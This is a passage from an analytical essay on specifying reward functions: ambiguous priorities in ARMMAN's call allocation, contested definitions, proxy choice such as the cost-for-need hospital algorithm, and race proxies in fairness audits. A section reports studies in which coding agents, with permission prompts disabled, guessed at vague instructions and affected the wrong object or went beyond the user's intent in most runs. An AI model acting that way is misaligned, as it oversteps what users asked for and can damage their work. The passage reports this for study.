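The omission may also have made little difference in the experiment. In the three sample runs that Behari and colleagues summarize, women with no income account for none of the listening. If the simulated groups contained few or no such women, the reference picked out the poorest women present. It would fail in a population like the invented one, which includes 60 women with no income.

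Counting like this can also improve a definition that people had thought complete. Adcock and Collier call such changes "friendly amendments." Their example is a definition of democracy based on free elections. Scholars who applied it to Central and South America found elected governments with little power over their own armies, so some added the requirement that an elected government actually be able to rule. An official at ARMMAN who saw 60 women with no income in the unfavored group could amend the definition in the same way, without reopening the question of whether to favor the poor.

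### Checking the answer key

The other reference rewards contain similar choices. One sentence asks for a slight preference for "the middle 40% of the population" by income, and its reference reward favors the three brackets from 10,001 to 25,000. These are the middle three of the seven brackets, not counting "no income", but they are unlikely to hold the middle of the population. In the invented population, the women in these brackets rank 651st to 980th from the lowest income, so only 50 of the 330 are in the middle 400. In the printed runs, women below these brackets did between 51% and 67% of the listening, and women above them did none. Shares of listening are only a rough guide to how many women are in each bracket, but the formula seems to favor the better-off.

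There is a clearer discrepancy in the sentence about women "who likely work early in the morning and late at night." The reference favors women who want calls from 8:30 to 10:30 in the morning or from 12:30 to 3:30 in the afternoon. It leaves out the slot from 7:30 to 9:30 in the evening, which the experimenters used for another sentence, about calls after 7 p.m. The afternoon slot might make sense if the sentence means that these women are free in the middle of the day, but then the morning slot is wrong. The reference is probably a mistake, since no single reading explains both slots.

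The loose sentence about "technical challenges in reaching the phone" has the same reference formula as a sentence about women who don't own their phone. One of the model's drafts also included women who can't read and women who prefer evening calls. That is a defensible reading, but both additions count as errors in the precision score.

These choices affect the scores. A model that followed the sentence and wrote the evening slot into the formula for late workers would lose precision. A model that took "bottom 12.5%" to mean the lowest of eight brackets, the only reading it could apply exactly from the list, would share no features with the reference. Tests of question answering have a similar problem. Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle (2026), in *Who is the richest club in the championship?*, used a language model to classify the questions in several common tests and found that between 16%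 and more than 50% were underspecified. When they rewrote those questions to be fully specified and kept the official answers, the tested models scored higher, so some of the apparent mistakes had been differences of interpretation.

The experimenters could reply that the reference reward is what they meant. Slife, Wright and Yanchar (2016), in *Using Operational Definitions in Research*, call this validity "by fiat." Their example is the psychologist Edward Tolman, who defined a rat's hunger as the time since its last meal. Two rats can go equally long without food and not be equally hungry, so someone has to argue that time without food is a good measure of hunger. Data can support that argument but can't complete it alone, because nobody can observe hunger directly and compare it with the measure. Likewise, whoever writes a reference reward should say what it leaves out and why it is still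 a fair reading of the sentence.

### Whether language models ask

A careful assistant given the 12.5% sentence would ask which 12.5% was meant. In the DLM, the model had no way to request clarification, and in EARS the model could send questions only to another copy of itself.

Several experiments from 2026 tested what models do when they could ask for clarification. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) gave ten models 1,000 factual questions, of which 575 were ambiguous, such as "Who was the president?" with no year. Most models recognized the ambiguous questions fairly well when asked to identify them, often 60–80% of the time. But when asked for an answer, the models usually gave one in more than 95% of cases. Even the models that asked most often included a clarifying question in only about 5% of their responses to ambiguous questions. Adding relevant Wikipedia passages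 made clarifying questions even rarer.

The gap between knowing and asking is probably smaller than these figures suggest. Most of the models also called many clear questions ambiguous, so part of their success came from a tendency to call questions ambiguous. The researchers had also asked for answers, and the models, from the generation of GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5, are now old. Their explanations of why a question was ambiguous are still relevant to reward design, because they mentioned scope much less often than people's explanations did. A question has ambiguous scope when it allows several levels of detail, and "an eighth of the women or an eighth of the brackets" is a similar ambiguity.

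Newer systems that act on a computer also tend to guess. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, tested Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode on 69 kinds of maintenance work, such as deleting old branches of a code project. They wrote each instruction in 32 versions, some exact and others with phrases like "the old one" that fitted several objects. Across five combinations of agent and model, the agent affected the wrong object or went further than the user intended in 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which it acted. Signs that a mistake would be serious barely reduced the agents' readiness to act. Ji and colleagues had switched off the usual requests for permission, so the agents' own judgment was the only safeguard.

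*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) separates the kinds of missing information. It takes 48 computer tasks and makes the goal, the background information or the constraints either ambiguous or absent. Five recent models attempted every version in four *harnesses*, the programs that connect a model to its tools, for 20,160 runs in total. The agents asked for clarification in 8.5–10.7% of the underspecified runs in three harnesses and in 26.6% in the fourth, so the software around a model can greatly affect whether it asks.

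Unclear constraints didn't stop the work as unclear goals often did. With the constraints missing, agents finished 77.5% of tasks, slightly more than with full instructions, and broke at least one intended rule in every task they finished. The violations are partly a product of the test's design, since an agent can't knowingly obey a rule it has never seen. The agents could have asked about constraints but rarely did. Huang and colleagues estimate that full answers to the agents' questions would have raised success by 24 percentage points where the goal was missing and by only about 3 where the constraints were unclear. A reward function with an undefined exception resembles the second case, because the code runs and the policy trains without anything prompting a question about women with no income.

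Telling a model to ask clarifying questions doesn't seem to be enough. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that prompted models either asked about every query or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information. They propose training with two rewards. The first teaches the model to ask useful questions by measuring how much the user's reply raises the probability of the known correct answer. The second teaches it when to ask, based on whether the query was labeled ambiguous. Both rewards need an answer key, and there may not be one for "the poorest mothers" because the people entitled to answer may disagree.

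### Who gets to define it

Adcock and Collier contrast "triangle," which has one accepted definition, with *contested concepts* such as democracy, whose meaning people dispute. Poverty and need are also contested. Scholars can handle this fairly easily, because each researcher can pick a definition, give reasons, and let readers prefer another. ARMMAN can't do that, because it has one call list each week and a woman can't opt into a different definition of "poor."

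The case for experts is that they know things the sentence leaves out, such as which women face the greatest medical risk. Behari and colleagues lean toward experts. They worked with ARMMAN to match their test sentences to health experts' goals, and they expect experts to monitor the results and step in when a request is unclear. They also endorse participatory design and more democratic criteria for allocating resources, though the system takes its instructions from whoever types the sentence.

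The women affected have a different claim, because they know whether a household's income reaches the mother and they live with the result. Wallach and colleagues describe how this kind of knowledge could change a definition of demeaning text. People with disabilities could point out that a list of harmful patterns leaves out calling them "inspirational," which its designers might have missed. Wallach and colleagues add that choosing some groups to protect means giving others less priority, and that people may feel excluded if the designers consult them only after the definition is fixed.

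Developers have the weakest claim to decide what poverty means, but they often do decide, because someone has to choose a feature number. They also know what the data can support. It would be sensible for the affected women and the health staff to settle the definition, and for developers to report what they can't measure and count how many people qualify under each reading. The women may still disagree with the staff, or with one another. Behari and colleagues cite the philosopher Norman Daniels, who argued that people can agree on a fair process for setting priorities more easily than on the principles behind them. A fair process would at least need rules for who votes, who can appeal and when the definition is reviewed.

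Some people will object that this turns a political question into a technical one. Whether a woman with no income of her own but a comfortable husband deserves a call before a poor widow is a question about justice, but once the answer appears in a document as "threshold: brackets −1 and 1," it may look like a finding. Adcock and Collier treat disputes over definitions as separate from validity, so a measure can be valid for a definition that many people reject. For example, the economist Joseph Schumpeter defined democracy by its procedures and left out social and economic outcomes. An accurate score on his definition would not resolve the objection of critics who think those outcomes belong in it. Similarly, a successful validity test is not evidence that ARMMAN is favoring the right women.

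Leaving the definition unstated still settles the question, but gives people less chance to object. The reference reward for the "bottom 12.5%" gave women with no income the same weight as the richest, and the only trace of that decision was the number 36 in a line of code. A health worker could dispute it if it were written in a sentence. The objection has some force, because vague wording can help people who disagree work together, and a written threshold may start a quarrel they had avoided. But ARMMAN has to draw up a list every week, and any reward that favors the poorest contains a cutoff or a sliding scale, whether or not anyone has agreed to it.

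## Choosing variables to stand for the priority

After people agree on how to define a priority, someone has to choose the variables to represent it. ARMMAN's staff might decide that poverty depends on income, debts and the number of people a household supports, but of these three, the list of facts that Behari and colleagues gave the language model includes only income, as a bracket. A proxy can fail by leaving out part of the construct or by including something that isn't part of it, and many proxies do both.

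### Omitted and foreign content

Samuel Messick, a psychologist who worked on educational testing, called these faults *construct underrepresentation* and *construct-irrelevant variance*. A mathematics exam without geometry underrepresents mathematics. An exam full of long word problems also measures reading, so a good mathematician who reads slowly will score too low. Jacobs and Wallach, who draw on Messick's work, combine the two into the requirement that a measure should include all the properties related to the construct and no others.

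A single formula can break both halves of that rule. For the sentence about "technical challenges in reaching the phone," Behari and colleagues' reference reward favors women who use a husband's or a family phone. After reflection, one draft favored women who used a husband's phone and had also registered through an NGO, ARMMAN or a health center. The draft lost recall by omitting women with a family phone. It also lost precision by adding the place of registration, which has no obvious bearing on whether a woman can get to a phone.

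### Signs and ingredients

Some variables reflect a construct and others make it up. Jacobs and Wallach's example of height shows the first relationship. A person's true height h causes each reading of the ruler, so reading number n is

$$\hat{h}_n = h + \epsilon_n$$

where ε is the error. Socioeconomic status works the other way around. Income, wealth, education and occupation contribute to a person's status, so a simple model might be

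$$\text{status} = w_1\,\text{income} + w_2\,\text{wealth} + w_3\,\text{education} + w_4\,\text{occupation}$$

Social scientists call variables of the first kind *reflective* and those of the second kind *formative*. A designer can drop a reflective variable more safely than a formative one. If ten height readings have independent errors of the same size, dropping one raises the error variance of the average by about 11%, but the average still measures height. Dropping wealth from the formula for status changes what the formula measures. The artist with a small income and a large inheritance moves down the scale, and collecting more data on income won't move her back up.

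Reflective variables should correlate with one another because they have a common cause, so a question whose answers don't correlate with the rest is a good candidate for removal. The same check can mislead a designer when the variables are formative, because those don't need to correlate. Suppose ARMMAN asked about both income and debt and found almost no correlation between them. A statistician who treated them as two signs of one hidden quantity might discard debt as a bad question, and a woman with a middling income and ruinous debts would then be left out of the favored group.

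Flake and Fried (2020), in *Measurement Schmeasurement*, point out that researchers can compute 1,023 different totals from a ten-item questionnaire, depending on which items they include. Most of those totals will rank people similarly if the items all reflect the same thing, but if the items make up the construct, each total may define it differently. Flake and Fried suggest six questions for researchers to answer in print, starting with what the construct is and why they chose this measure. The last is whether they made up a measure on the spot and, if so, why they didn't use an existing one and what evidence supports theirs. Most reward terms that a language model drafts are new measures of this kind, and the model normally gives no such evidence.

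### Cost in place of need

The best-known case of a badly chosen proxy comes from American health care. Hospitals run "high-risk care management" programs, which give patients with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are scarce, so hospitals use commercial algorithms to find the patients who most need this care. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined one of the most widely used algorithms in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019).

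The algorithm takes a year of a patient's insurance claims, including diagnoses, medications and costs, and predicts how much the patient's care will cost the following year. It does not use race. At the hospital studied, patients above the 97th percentile of the score qualified automatically for the program, and doctors received a prompt to consider anyone above the 55th.

Obermeyer and colleagues had the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015, along with their later costs and medical records. They asked whether patients with the same score R were equally ill, whatever their race:

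$$E[H \mid R, \text{Black}] = E[H \mid R, \text{White}]$$

H is the number of active chronic conditions and E is the average. The equation did not hold. At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had 4.8 conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes and worse anemia than White patients with the same score.

The algorithm nevertheless predicted cost accurately. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995, and the two groups' costs were also close at the top of the scale. But Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. They had less surgery and specialist care, and more emergency visits and dialysis. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest poverty, discrimination and distrust of doctors as likely reasons. Cost therefore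 omits untreated needs and partly reflects access to care, which is separate from need. A more accurate prediction of cost would have reproduced the same bias.

They trained three new models on the same kind of data, each with a different *label* (the quantity a model learns to predict), to see how much the label matters. The table describes the 3% of patients whom each model scored highest.

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients |
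|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each of these labels seems like a sensible measure of who would benefit, and all three models found patients who were both costly and ill. But the share of Black patients among those selected almost doubled from the first model to the last.

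The study is most often quoted for a larger estimate, that removing the bias would raise the Black share of automatic enrollments from 17.7% to 46.5%. That estimate comes from a simulation that replaced healthier White patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the margin. The 26.7% figure is a better guide to what a new label can do, because the simulation used illnesses that no model could have fully known in advance and never brought in a sick White patient from below the cutoff.

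Doctors' judgment corrected little of the problem. Of the patients who joined the program, 19.2% were Black, compared with the 18.3% expected if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores. The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active conditions than White patients with the same scores. Replacing the cost label with an index of cost and health cut this excess by 84%, to 7,758.

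### What researchers have found since

The pattern extends beyond one hospital. *Understanding racial bias in health using the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey data* (2019) reports that among the top tenth of spenders in a national survey, Black patients were in worse health than White patients.

Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*, returned to the case using synthetic records that Obermeyer and colleagues had released. They converted the commercial score into a predicted number of chronic conditions. The average prediction of 1.35 conditions nearly matched the actual average of 1.36, but this concealed a prediction that was too low by 0.78 for a third of the records, mostly patients with hypertension and many earlier illnesses. Black patients were more likely to be in that group, and within it the score underestimated their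 illness by 0.61 conditions more than White patients'.

They also compared two models that differed only in their label. With the illness label, the overall gap between Black and White patients was 0.13 conditions, 0.47 smaller than with the cost label. The cost model also overestimated women's illness by 0.73 conditions more than men's, while the illness model showed no such gap. A proxy can therefore understate one group's need while overstating another's, so checking for the expected bias isn't enough. Since the records are synthetic, these figures may not match the real patients'.

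Researchers disagree somewhat about what to do when cost is the only label available. *Patient-Centered Appraisal of Race-Free Clinical Risk Assessment* (2021) quotes advice from Obermeyer and colleagues' *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* that a model with a biased target will be biased whatever its inputs. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023) reanalyzes the hospital data and concludes that leaving out some predictors can make such a model both fairer and more accurate about need. The two positions are compatible. Changing the inputs can't make cost equivalent to need, but a model with many inputs can probably learn who spends heavily for reasons other than illness, which a simpler model is less able to do.

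The illness label is also a proxy. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) describes a model that used age, race or ethnicity, and body mass index to predict whether a doctor had diagnosed a patient with diabetes. When compared with data that also included blood tests, the model underestimated the risk of diabetes for every group, and especially for Black, Asian and Hispanic patients. If doctors miss more illness in Black patients, then counting recorded conditions understates their need too, though less than cost does. Modenesi and colleagues note that an audit can't detect bias in the outcome it uses as its standard. Researchers could examine the cost label only because they also had data on illness.

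### From thirty seconds to a healthy baby

ARMMAN's 30-second test of engagement is a proxy too. Behari and colleagues put the average message at 115 seconds. A woman who hangs up after 31 seconds counts the same as one who hears everything, and a woman who hangs up after 29 counts the same as one who never answers. Several links connect a recorded week of engagement to anyone's health:

| Link | How it might fail |
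|---|---|
| The mother herself is listening | Her husband has the phone, or someone answers and puts it down |
| She hears the advice she needs | It comes in the other 85 seconds |
| She understands and believes it | Her family has told her the opposite |
| She can act on it | The household can't afford the food or the trip to the clinic |
| Acting on it improves her health or the baby's | She was doing it already, or has a problem that advice can't fix |

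If each of the five links held four times in five, independently of the others, only about a third of engaged weeks would do any good. Those odds are invented, but they show how five fairly reliable links can make an unreliable chain. The measure also doesn't count a woman who gets the same advice at a clinic and follows it.

The links may also fail more often for the poorest women, which matters more when the reward is meant to favor them. A woman who shares a phone may have less listening recorded than an equally interested woman with her own phone, much as Black patients had lower recorded costs than equally ill white patients. And if she can't afford what the message recommends, each week of listening that is recorded for her represents less improvement in health.

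ARMMAN could check this the way Obermeyer and colleagues did, by comparing mothers with equal recorded listening to see whether the poorest were as likely as the others to take their supplements or have a baby of healthy weight. Dasgupta and colleagues' comparison of women who took a call with women who got none doesn't answer that question. The check might not need much data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes a method that identified the least biased label in the American hospital data using 1,024 records, 3% of the total. However, ARMMAN would first have to collect the health outcomes, which the hospital already had.

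### Choosing terms on a causal graph

ARMMAN could also add some of the later links to the reward as separate terms. But every measurement costs money, and rewarding several steps of one chain would be double counting. Shi and Knox propose a method for choosing among the candidates. The designer draws a graph with an arrow from each variable to the variables it affects, and the arrows can't form loops. The designer then gives each variable a cost and marks the ones that the reward must account for, called *demand nodes*.

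The method depends on a definition of *coverage*. A selected set S covers a variable if either of these is true:

- the variable is in S;
- the variable has at least one cause in the graph, and S covers all of its causes.

The aim is to find the cheapest set that covers every demand node. Here is an invented graph for ARMMAN, with the cost of measuring each variable in parentheses:

$$\text{listening (1)} \rightarrow \text{taking supplements (6)} \rightarrow \text{birth weight (10)}$$

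$$\text{household money (4)} \rightarrow \text{taking supplements (6)}$$

Birth weight is the only demand node. The main options are:

| Variables selected | Cost | Do they cover birth weight? |
|---|---|---|
| Birth weight | 10 | Yes, directly |
| Taking supplements | 6 | Yes, as its only cause in the graph |
| Listening and household money | 5 | Yes, because they cover taking supplements |
| Listening | 1 | No, because household money remains uncovered |

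The method therefore selects listening and household money.

With four variables, a person can compare the options by hand. For larger graphs, Shi and Knox prove that a set covers the demand nodes exactly when it blocks every path that leads to them from a variable with no causes. If a path contained no selected variable, its first variable would be uncovered, and so would every later one, including the demand node. The set that blocks all these paths at the lowest total measurement cost is a *minimum cut*, which standard algorithms find quickly.

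The definition gives the right result in the hospital case. Need and access to care both affect cost, so the arrows run from them to cost. Coverage passes only from causes to effects, so a designer who marked need as a demand node could not cover it by measuring cost.

### Whether causes can replace an effect

The method assumes that a designer who measures all the causes of an effect doesn't have to measure the effect. But the method only considers causes that are in the graph. If the designer of the ARMMAN graph forgets household money, listening becomes the graph's only cause of taking supplements, and the method selects listening alone at a cost of 1. Listening is ARMMAN's existing reward, and nothing in the calculation shows that a cause is missing. Birth weight also depends on infections, the mother's build and whether she is carrying twins, and any list of its causes is likely to be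 incomplete.

A complete list would still not be enough, because the designer also has to know how the causes combine. Suppose a woman takes supplements only if she has both heard the advice and has the money. In one village, one woman has both and her neighbor has neither, so one of them takes supplements. In another, one woman has heard the advice but has no money, and her neighbor has money but hasn't heard the advice, so neither does. A reward of the form

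$$R = w_1\,\text{listening} + w_2\,\text{money}$$

gives both villages a total of w₁ + w₂, whatever the weights. Shi and Knox use weighted sums but allow nonlinear terms, so a designer could add listening × money. The coverage rule doesn't call for that term, though, and to find out that the reward needs it, someone has to observe who takes supplements. Causes can replace an effect only after somebody has measured the effect well enough to learn how it depends on them.

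The substitution can also undo the first step of Shi and Knox's own process, which replaces "avoid traffic" and "avoid construction" with "minimize time." If a designer's graph lists traffic and construction as easily measured causes of trip time, the process may select them again. A car rewarded for avoiding traffic could then take a long, empty road and arrive late.

### Acceleration in place of collisions

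For "minimize collisions," Shi and Knox give the example of measuring peak acceleration or *jerk*, the rate at which acceleration changes. These measures will register most serious crashes, because a crash changes a car's speed abruptly. But so does braking hard to avoid a crash, and hitting a person may not.

A rough calculation shows how badly this can go. A 1,500 kg car moving at 5 meters per second hits a 75 kg pedestrian and carries the person along. By conservation of momentum, the car slows to

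$$\frac{1500 \times 5}{1500 + 75} \approx 4.76 \text{ m/s}$$

which is a loss of 0.24 m/s. If the impact lasts a tenth of a second, the average deceleration is 2.4 m/s², and the peak might be twice that. An emergency stop on a dry road reaches about 8 m/s². A reward that penalized only peak acceleration would therefore score hitting the pedestrian above braking in time. Jerk does better, because an impact is more sudden than braking, but potholes and curbs also produce high jerk.

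Acceleration is an effect of collisions, as cost is an effect of need, so the coverage rule ought to reject it. But it can't, because Shi and Knox convert objectives into measurable variables before they draw the graph, so collisions no longer appear in it. They advise designers to use several proxies when a system could exploit one, but here it would be easier to measure collisions directly, which a driving simulator can usually do. Acceleration and jerk would suit their other objective, passenger discomfort, much better. Shi and Knox pair acceleration with collisions only as an illustration and report no experiments with the pairing.

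### Whether proxies are the fault

Some critics object to more than a poor choice of variables. When a simple metric replaces a complex value, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls it *value capture*. As Neth explains in *Against Proxy Optimization*, Nguyen objects that the metric distorts what people care about. At ARMMAN, managers who joined to help mothers stay healthy could come to care mainly about the listening rate.

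Neth agrees that something goes wrong in such cases but doesn't think distortion explains it. Every proxy leaves something out by definition, and people need proxies when a value is too complex to measure. The better question is when pursuing one makes things worse. Neth gives an example with two goods, happiness x and beauty y. Their total value is x + y, neither can fall below zero, and limited resources require that

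$$2^x + 2^y \le 20$$

The best possible result is about 3.32 each of happiness and beauty, a total of 6.64. Someone who can measure only happiness, and maximizes it, ends up with x = 4.25 and y = 0. Maximizing this proxy raises the total from 4 to 4.25 if they started with 2 of each, but lowers it from 6 to 4.25 if they started with 3 of each, because they had more beauty to lose.

A proxy is most dangerous when it omits something valuable that the current arrangement already provides. ARMMAN's reward gives no credit for the time a health worker spends answering a mother's questions during a call. If workers now do this well, a reward for listening puts it at risk, but if they already rush every call, there is less to lose. Neth also measures the loss from using a proxy as the gap between the best possible result and the one the proxy leads to, here 6.64 − 4.25 = 2.39. Finding and pursuing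 the true value is worthwhile if the resources needed are worth less than that. ARMMAN can't calculate such a figure, but it can use the same reasoning to decide whether a health survey is worth its price.

Neth still argues that harm is likely in the long run if a system pursues a fixed proxy hard enough. Nguyen's objection also holds in part, because Neth's model keeps the true value fixed while the proxy changes the world, and can't represent people whose values change to fit the metric. If ARMMAN's managers came to regard listening as the goal, they would see no loss in the second case above and no reason to pay for a survey. This is an argument for collecting some health data regularly, even if none of it enters the reward.

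## Variables that stand in for protected attributes

The hospital algorithm that predicted costs never used race, yet it ranked Black patients below White patients who were no sicker. Race, caste, religion and sex are *protected attributes*, meaning that law or ethics restricts treating people unequally because of them. Variables that correlate with a protected attribute get into reward functions in two ways.

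Designers sometimes use such a variable deliberately because nobody has recorded who belongs to the group. A health program might favor certain neighborhoods to reach a neglected minority, or a regulator might estimate borrowers' race from their names to check whether a lender treats them equally. Anyone using a proxy this way needs to know how often it puts people in the wrong group. At other times, a designer picks a term, such as the language a woman speaks, for an unrelated reason, and it happens to favor one group. The designer then needs to measure how much the term favors each group. If the protected attribute isn't recorded, that usually requires a deliberate proxy to estimate it.

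### Why deleting the attribute isn't enough

Removing race or religion from the data before anyone writes the reward may not prevent unequal treatment. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2019) gives an example. A lender has 100 applicants from an advantaged group A and 100 from a disadvantaged group B. In the high-income neighborhood live 70 applicants from group A and 30 from group B, and the other 30 and 70 live in the low-income neighborhood. The lender approves everyone with a high income, rejects everyone with a low one, and never looks at race. It approves 70% of group A and 30% of group B.

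The same thing happens with a reward R that depends only on recorded features z. A group's average reward is

$$E[R \mid \text{group}] = \sum_z R(z)\,P(z \mid \text{group})$$

Deleting the protected attribute changes only R(z). The other factor in a group's average reward, P(z | group), stays the same. It is the share of the group with each set of features z. If the groups differ in income, address or language, their average rewards will normally differ too.

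*Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (Kallus, Mao and Zhou, 2019) describes two kinds of discrimination in American law. *Disparate treatment* means intentionally treating someone differently because of a protected attribute. *Disparate impact* means harming one group more than another, even through a rule that looks neutral. Deleting the attribute may prevent disparate treatment, but it can leave a disparate impact in place and remove the data that would reveal it.

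### Estimating race from a name and an address

When race is missing, American researchers and regulators often estimate it with *Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding* (BISG), a method that began in health research. BISG calculates the probability that a person belongs to racial group r, given a surname s and an area of residence g. Bayes' rule makes that probability proportional to the product

$$w_r = P(r \mid s) \times P(g \mid r,s)$$

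Census tables supply P(r | s), the racial makeup of people with each surname. They don't normally supply P(g | r,s), the share of people with that race and surname who live in the area. BISG therefore replaces it with P(g | r), the share of all people of that race who live there. It then divides each group's product by the total for all groups, so that the probabilities add up to 1:

$$w_r \approx P(r \mid s) \times P(g \mid r), \qquad \text{probability of group } r = \frac{w_r}{\sum_k w_k}$$

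In an invented example, a country has 40 million Black residents, 200 million White residents and nobody else. Of the people with a certain surname, 30% are Black. One person with that surname lives in a neighborhood with 4,000 Black and 2,000 White residents.

| | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| P(r \| s), from the surname | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| P(g \| r), from the address | 4,000 / 40 million = 0.0001 | 2,000 / 200 million = 0.00001 |
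| Product | 0.00003 | 0.000007 |
| Probability | 81% | 19% |

The combined estimate of 81% is higher than the estimate from the surname (30%) or the neighborhood (67%) alone, because both are well above the national share of 17% and each adds evidence. The address makes a large difference, since someone with the same surname in a neighborhood of 100 Black and 5,900 White residents has only about a 3.5% chance of being Black.

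Replacing P(g | r,s) with P(g | r) assumes that surname and address are independent among people of the same race. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2026) notes that this can fail because relatives with the same surname may live near each other. Suppose 18 members of one White family with this surname live in the first neighborhood. BISG gives each of them an 81% chance of being Black, so an auditor who assigns everyone to their most likely group gets all 18 wrong. A later version, BIFSG, adds first names and assumes that, within each race, they are also independent of surnames and addresses.

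### What wrong labels do to a gap

Suppose an auditor uses such labels to compare what two groups pay for insurance. Group B makes up 70% of the people labeled B and 5% of the people labeled A. Group B really pays $100 a year more than group A.

Assume first that the errors are unrelated to the price, so that mislabeled people pay the same on average as the rest of their own group. People labeled B then pay 0.70 × 100 = $70 more than group A's true average. People labeled A pay 0.05 × 100 = $5 more than it. The auditor finds a gap of

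$$(0.70 - 0.05) \times 100 = 65$$

and misses more than a third of the difference. A larger sample would only make the auditor more confident of the 65.

Errors in labels based on addresses are usually related to the outcome, because where people live also affects their income, loans and insurance. In Chen and colleagues' example of two neighborhoods, an auditor who assigns everyone to their most likely group puts everyone in the high-income neighborhood in group A and everyone in the low-income one in group B. This is a *thresholded* estimate. In its general form, the auditor labels only people whose probability of belonging to a group exceeds a chosen threshold and discards the rest.

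Chen and colleagues propose a *weighted* estimate instead. It counts someone with a 70% chance of belonging to group A as 0.7 of a person in group A and 0.3 of a person in group B. The estimated average outcome for group u is

$$\hat{\mu}(u) = \frac{\sum_i P(A_i = u \mid Z_i)\,Y_i}{\sum_i P(A_i = u \mid Z_i)}$$

where A_i is person i's group, Z_i is the proxy, here the neighborhood, and Y_i is 1 if the lender approves the loan and 0 if not. The table compares the two estimates for four lenders. Each gap is group A's approval rate minus group B's, in percentage points. Chen and colleagues supply the second and third lenders, and the other two are invented.

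| How the lender decides | True gap | Thresholded | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves all of group A and none of group B | 100 | 40 | 16 |
| Approves everyone in the high-income neighborhood and nobody in the other | 40 | 100 | 40 |
| High-income: 70% of A, 80% of B. Low-income: 20% of A, 30% of B | 10 | 46 | 18 |
| High-income: 80% of A, 70% of B. Low-income: 30% of A, 20% of B | 30 | 54 | 22 |

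With the first lender, the errors are unrelated to the outcome within each group, and the thresholded gap shrinks to 70% − 30% = 40% of its true size. With the second, every mislabeled member of group B has a loan and every mislabeled member of group A doesn't, so the errors raise A's measured loan rate and lower B's, and the gap grows from 40 to 100 percentage points.

The weighted estimate is exactly right for the second lender because neighbors from the two groups fare equally well there. Chen and colleagues prove that, in large samples, only differences in outcomes between such neighbors bias the estimate. The estimate is too small when the advantaged group does better than its neighbors from the other group and too large when it does worse.

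They tested both estimates on about 17 million American mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012, which include applicants' self-reported race. The public records omit surnames, so the researchers estimated race from the census tract alone. Thresholding overstated the gaps in approval between White applicants and Black or Hispanic ones. Weighting understated them for the same reason it does with the fourth lender. Most people lived in tracts where White applicants were approved at a higher rate than their Black or Hispanic neighbors.

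Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 increased the share of applicants without a label from 6.5% to 63% and made the overstatement worse. The error at 0.5 was smaller only where two opposite biases partly canceled, and they may not cancel in other data, so this result isn't a good argument for a low threshold. For Asian and Pacific Islander applicants, who tend to live in more mixed areas, thresholding could err in either direction, while the weighted estimate was nearly right.

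### Voters and car insurance in North Carolina

Xin and colleagues separated the effect of wrong labels from the effect of related errors. They used BIFSG to estimate the race of 1,851,858 North Carolina voters, whose registration records include self-reported race. They then assigned each voter a monthly car insurance premium equal to the average quote for a standard driver of the same age and sex in the same ZIP code.

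The table shows how far each group's average premium exceeds that of White voters, in dollars a month. For the middle column, the researchers gave every voter the average premium of their self-reported group and then compared voters by estimated race. This removes any link between errors and premiums within a group.

| Group | Self-reported race | Wrong labels alone | Estimated race |
|---|---|---|---|
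| Black | 2.655 | 1.712 | 3.421 |
| Hispanic | 3.546 | 2.524 | 3.323 |
| Asian | 2.041 | 1.677 | 1.765 |
| Other | 2.533 | 1.330 | 2.928 |

The middle figure for Black voters is close to what the simple arithmetic predicts. About 74% of the voters labeled Black were Black, as were about 11% of those labeled White. Multiplying 2.655 by the difference between the unrounded shares gives 1.68. The small gap between 1.68 and the middle figure comes from the other groups.

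The actual estimate, 3.421, is twice as large and exceeds the true gap. Xin and colleagues trace much of this to geography. In a ZIP code with 100 more Black voters than the overall share would predict, the number of Black labels was typically about 122 higher. (The paper's formula gives this error the opposite sign, but the averages in its tables fit only this reading.) White voters in mostly Black areas were therefore often labeled Black, and premiums in those areas tended to be higher.

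After adjusting for age, sex and local income, poverty and unemployment, the gap for Black voters was still larger by estimated race (2.272) than by self-reported race (1.736), though for Asian voters the two figures were almost identical. The size of the distortion may be particular to this dataset. People may not have paid these premiums, which vary only by ZIP code, age and sex, so an error connected with address was bound to affect the results. Real premiums also depend on driving records and credit, which could weaken or strengthen the connection between the error and the premiums.

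The same labels would work poorly for reaching Black voters. BIFSG correctly labeled only 65% of Black voters, compared with 91% of White voters, so a program that relied on it would miss more than a third of the Black voters it was trying to reach. About a quarter of the people it labeled Black would belong to other groups, since 74% of those labels were correct.

### A range in place of a number

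Chen and colleagues could tell which way each estimate erred because they had the applicants' own answers. An auditor who needs a proxy lacks those answers, and typically has one dataset with outcomes and addresses and another with addresses and race, with no way to match individuals between them.

Kallus and colleagues show that, in general, many different gaps fit such data equally well. Within an area z, the share of people who both belong to group A and get a loan must satisfy

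$$\max\{0,\ P(Y{=}1 \mid z) + P(A \mid z) - 1\} \ \le\ P(A, Y{=}1 \mid z) \ \le\ \min\{P(Y{=}1 \mid z),\ P(A \mid z)\}$$

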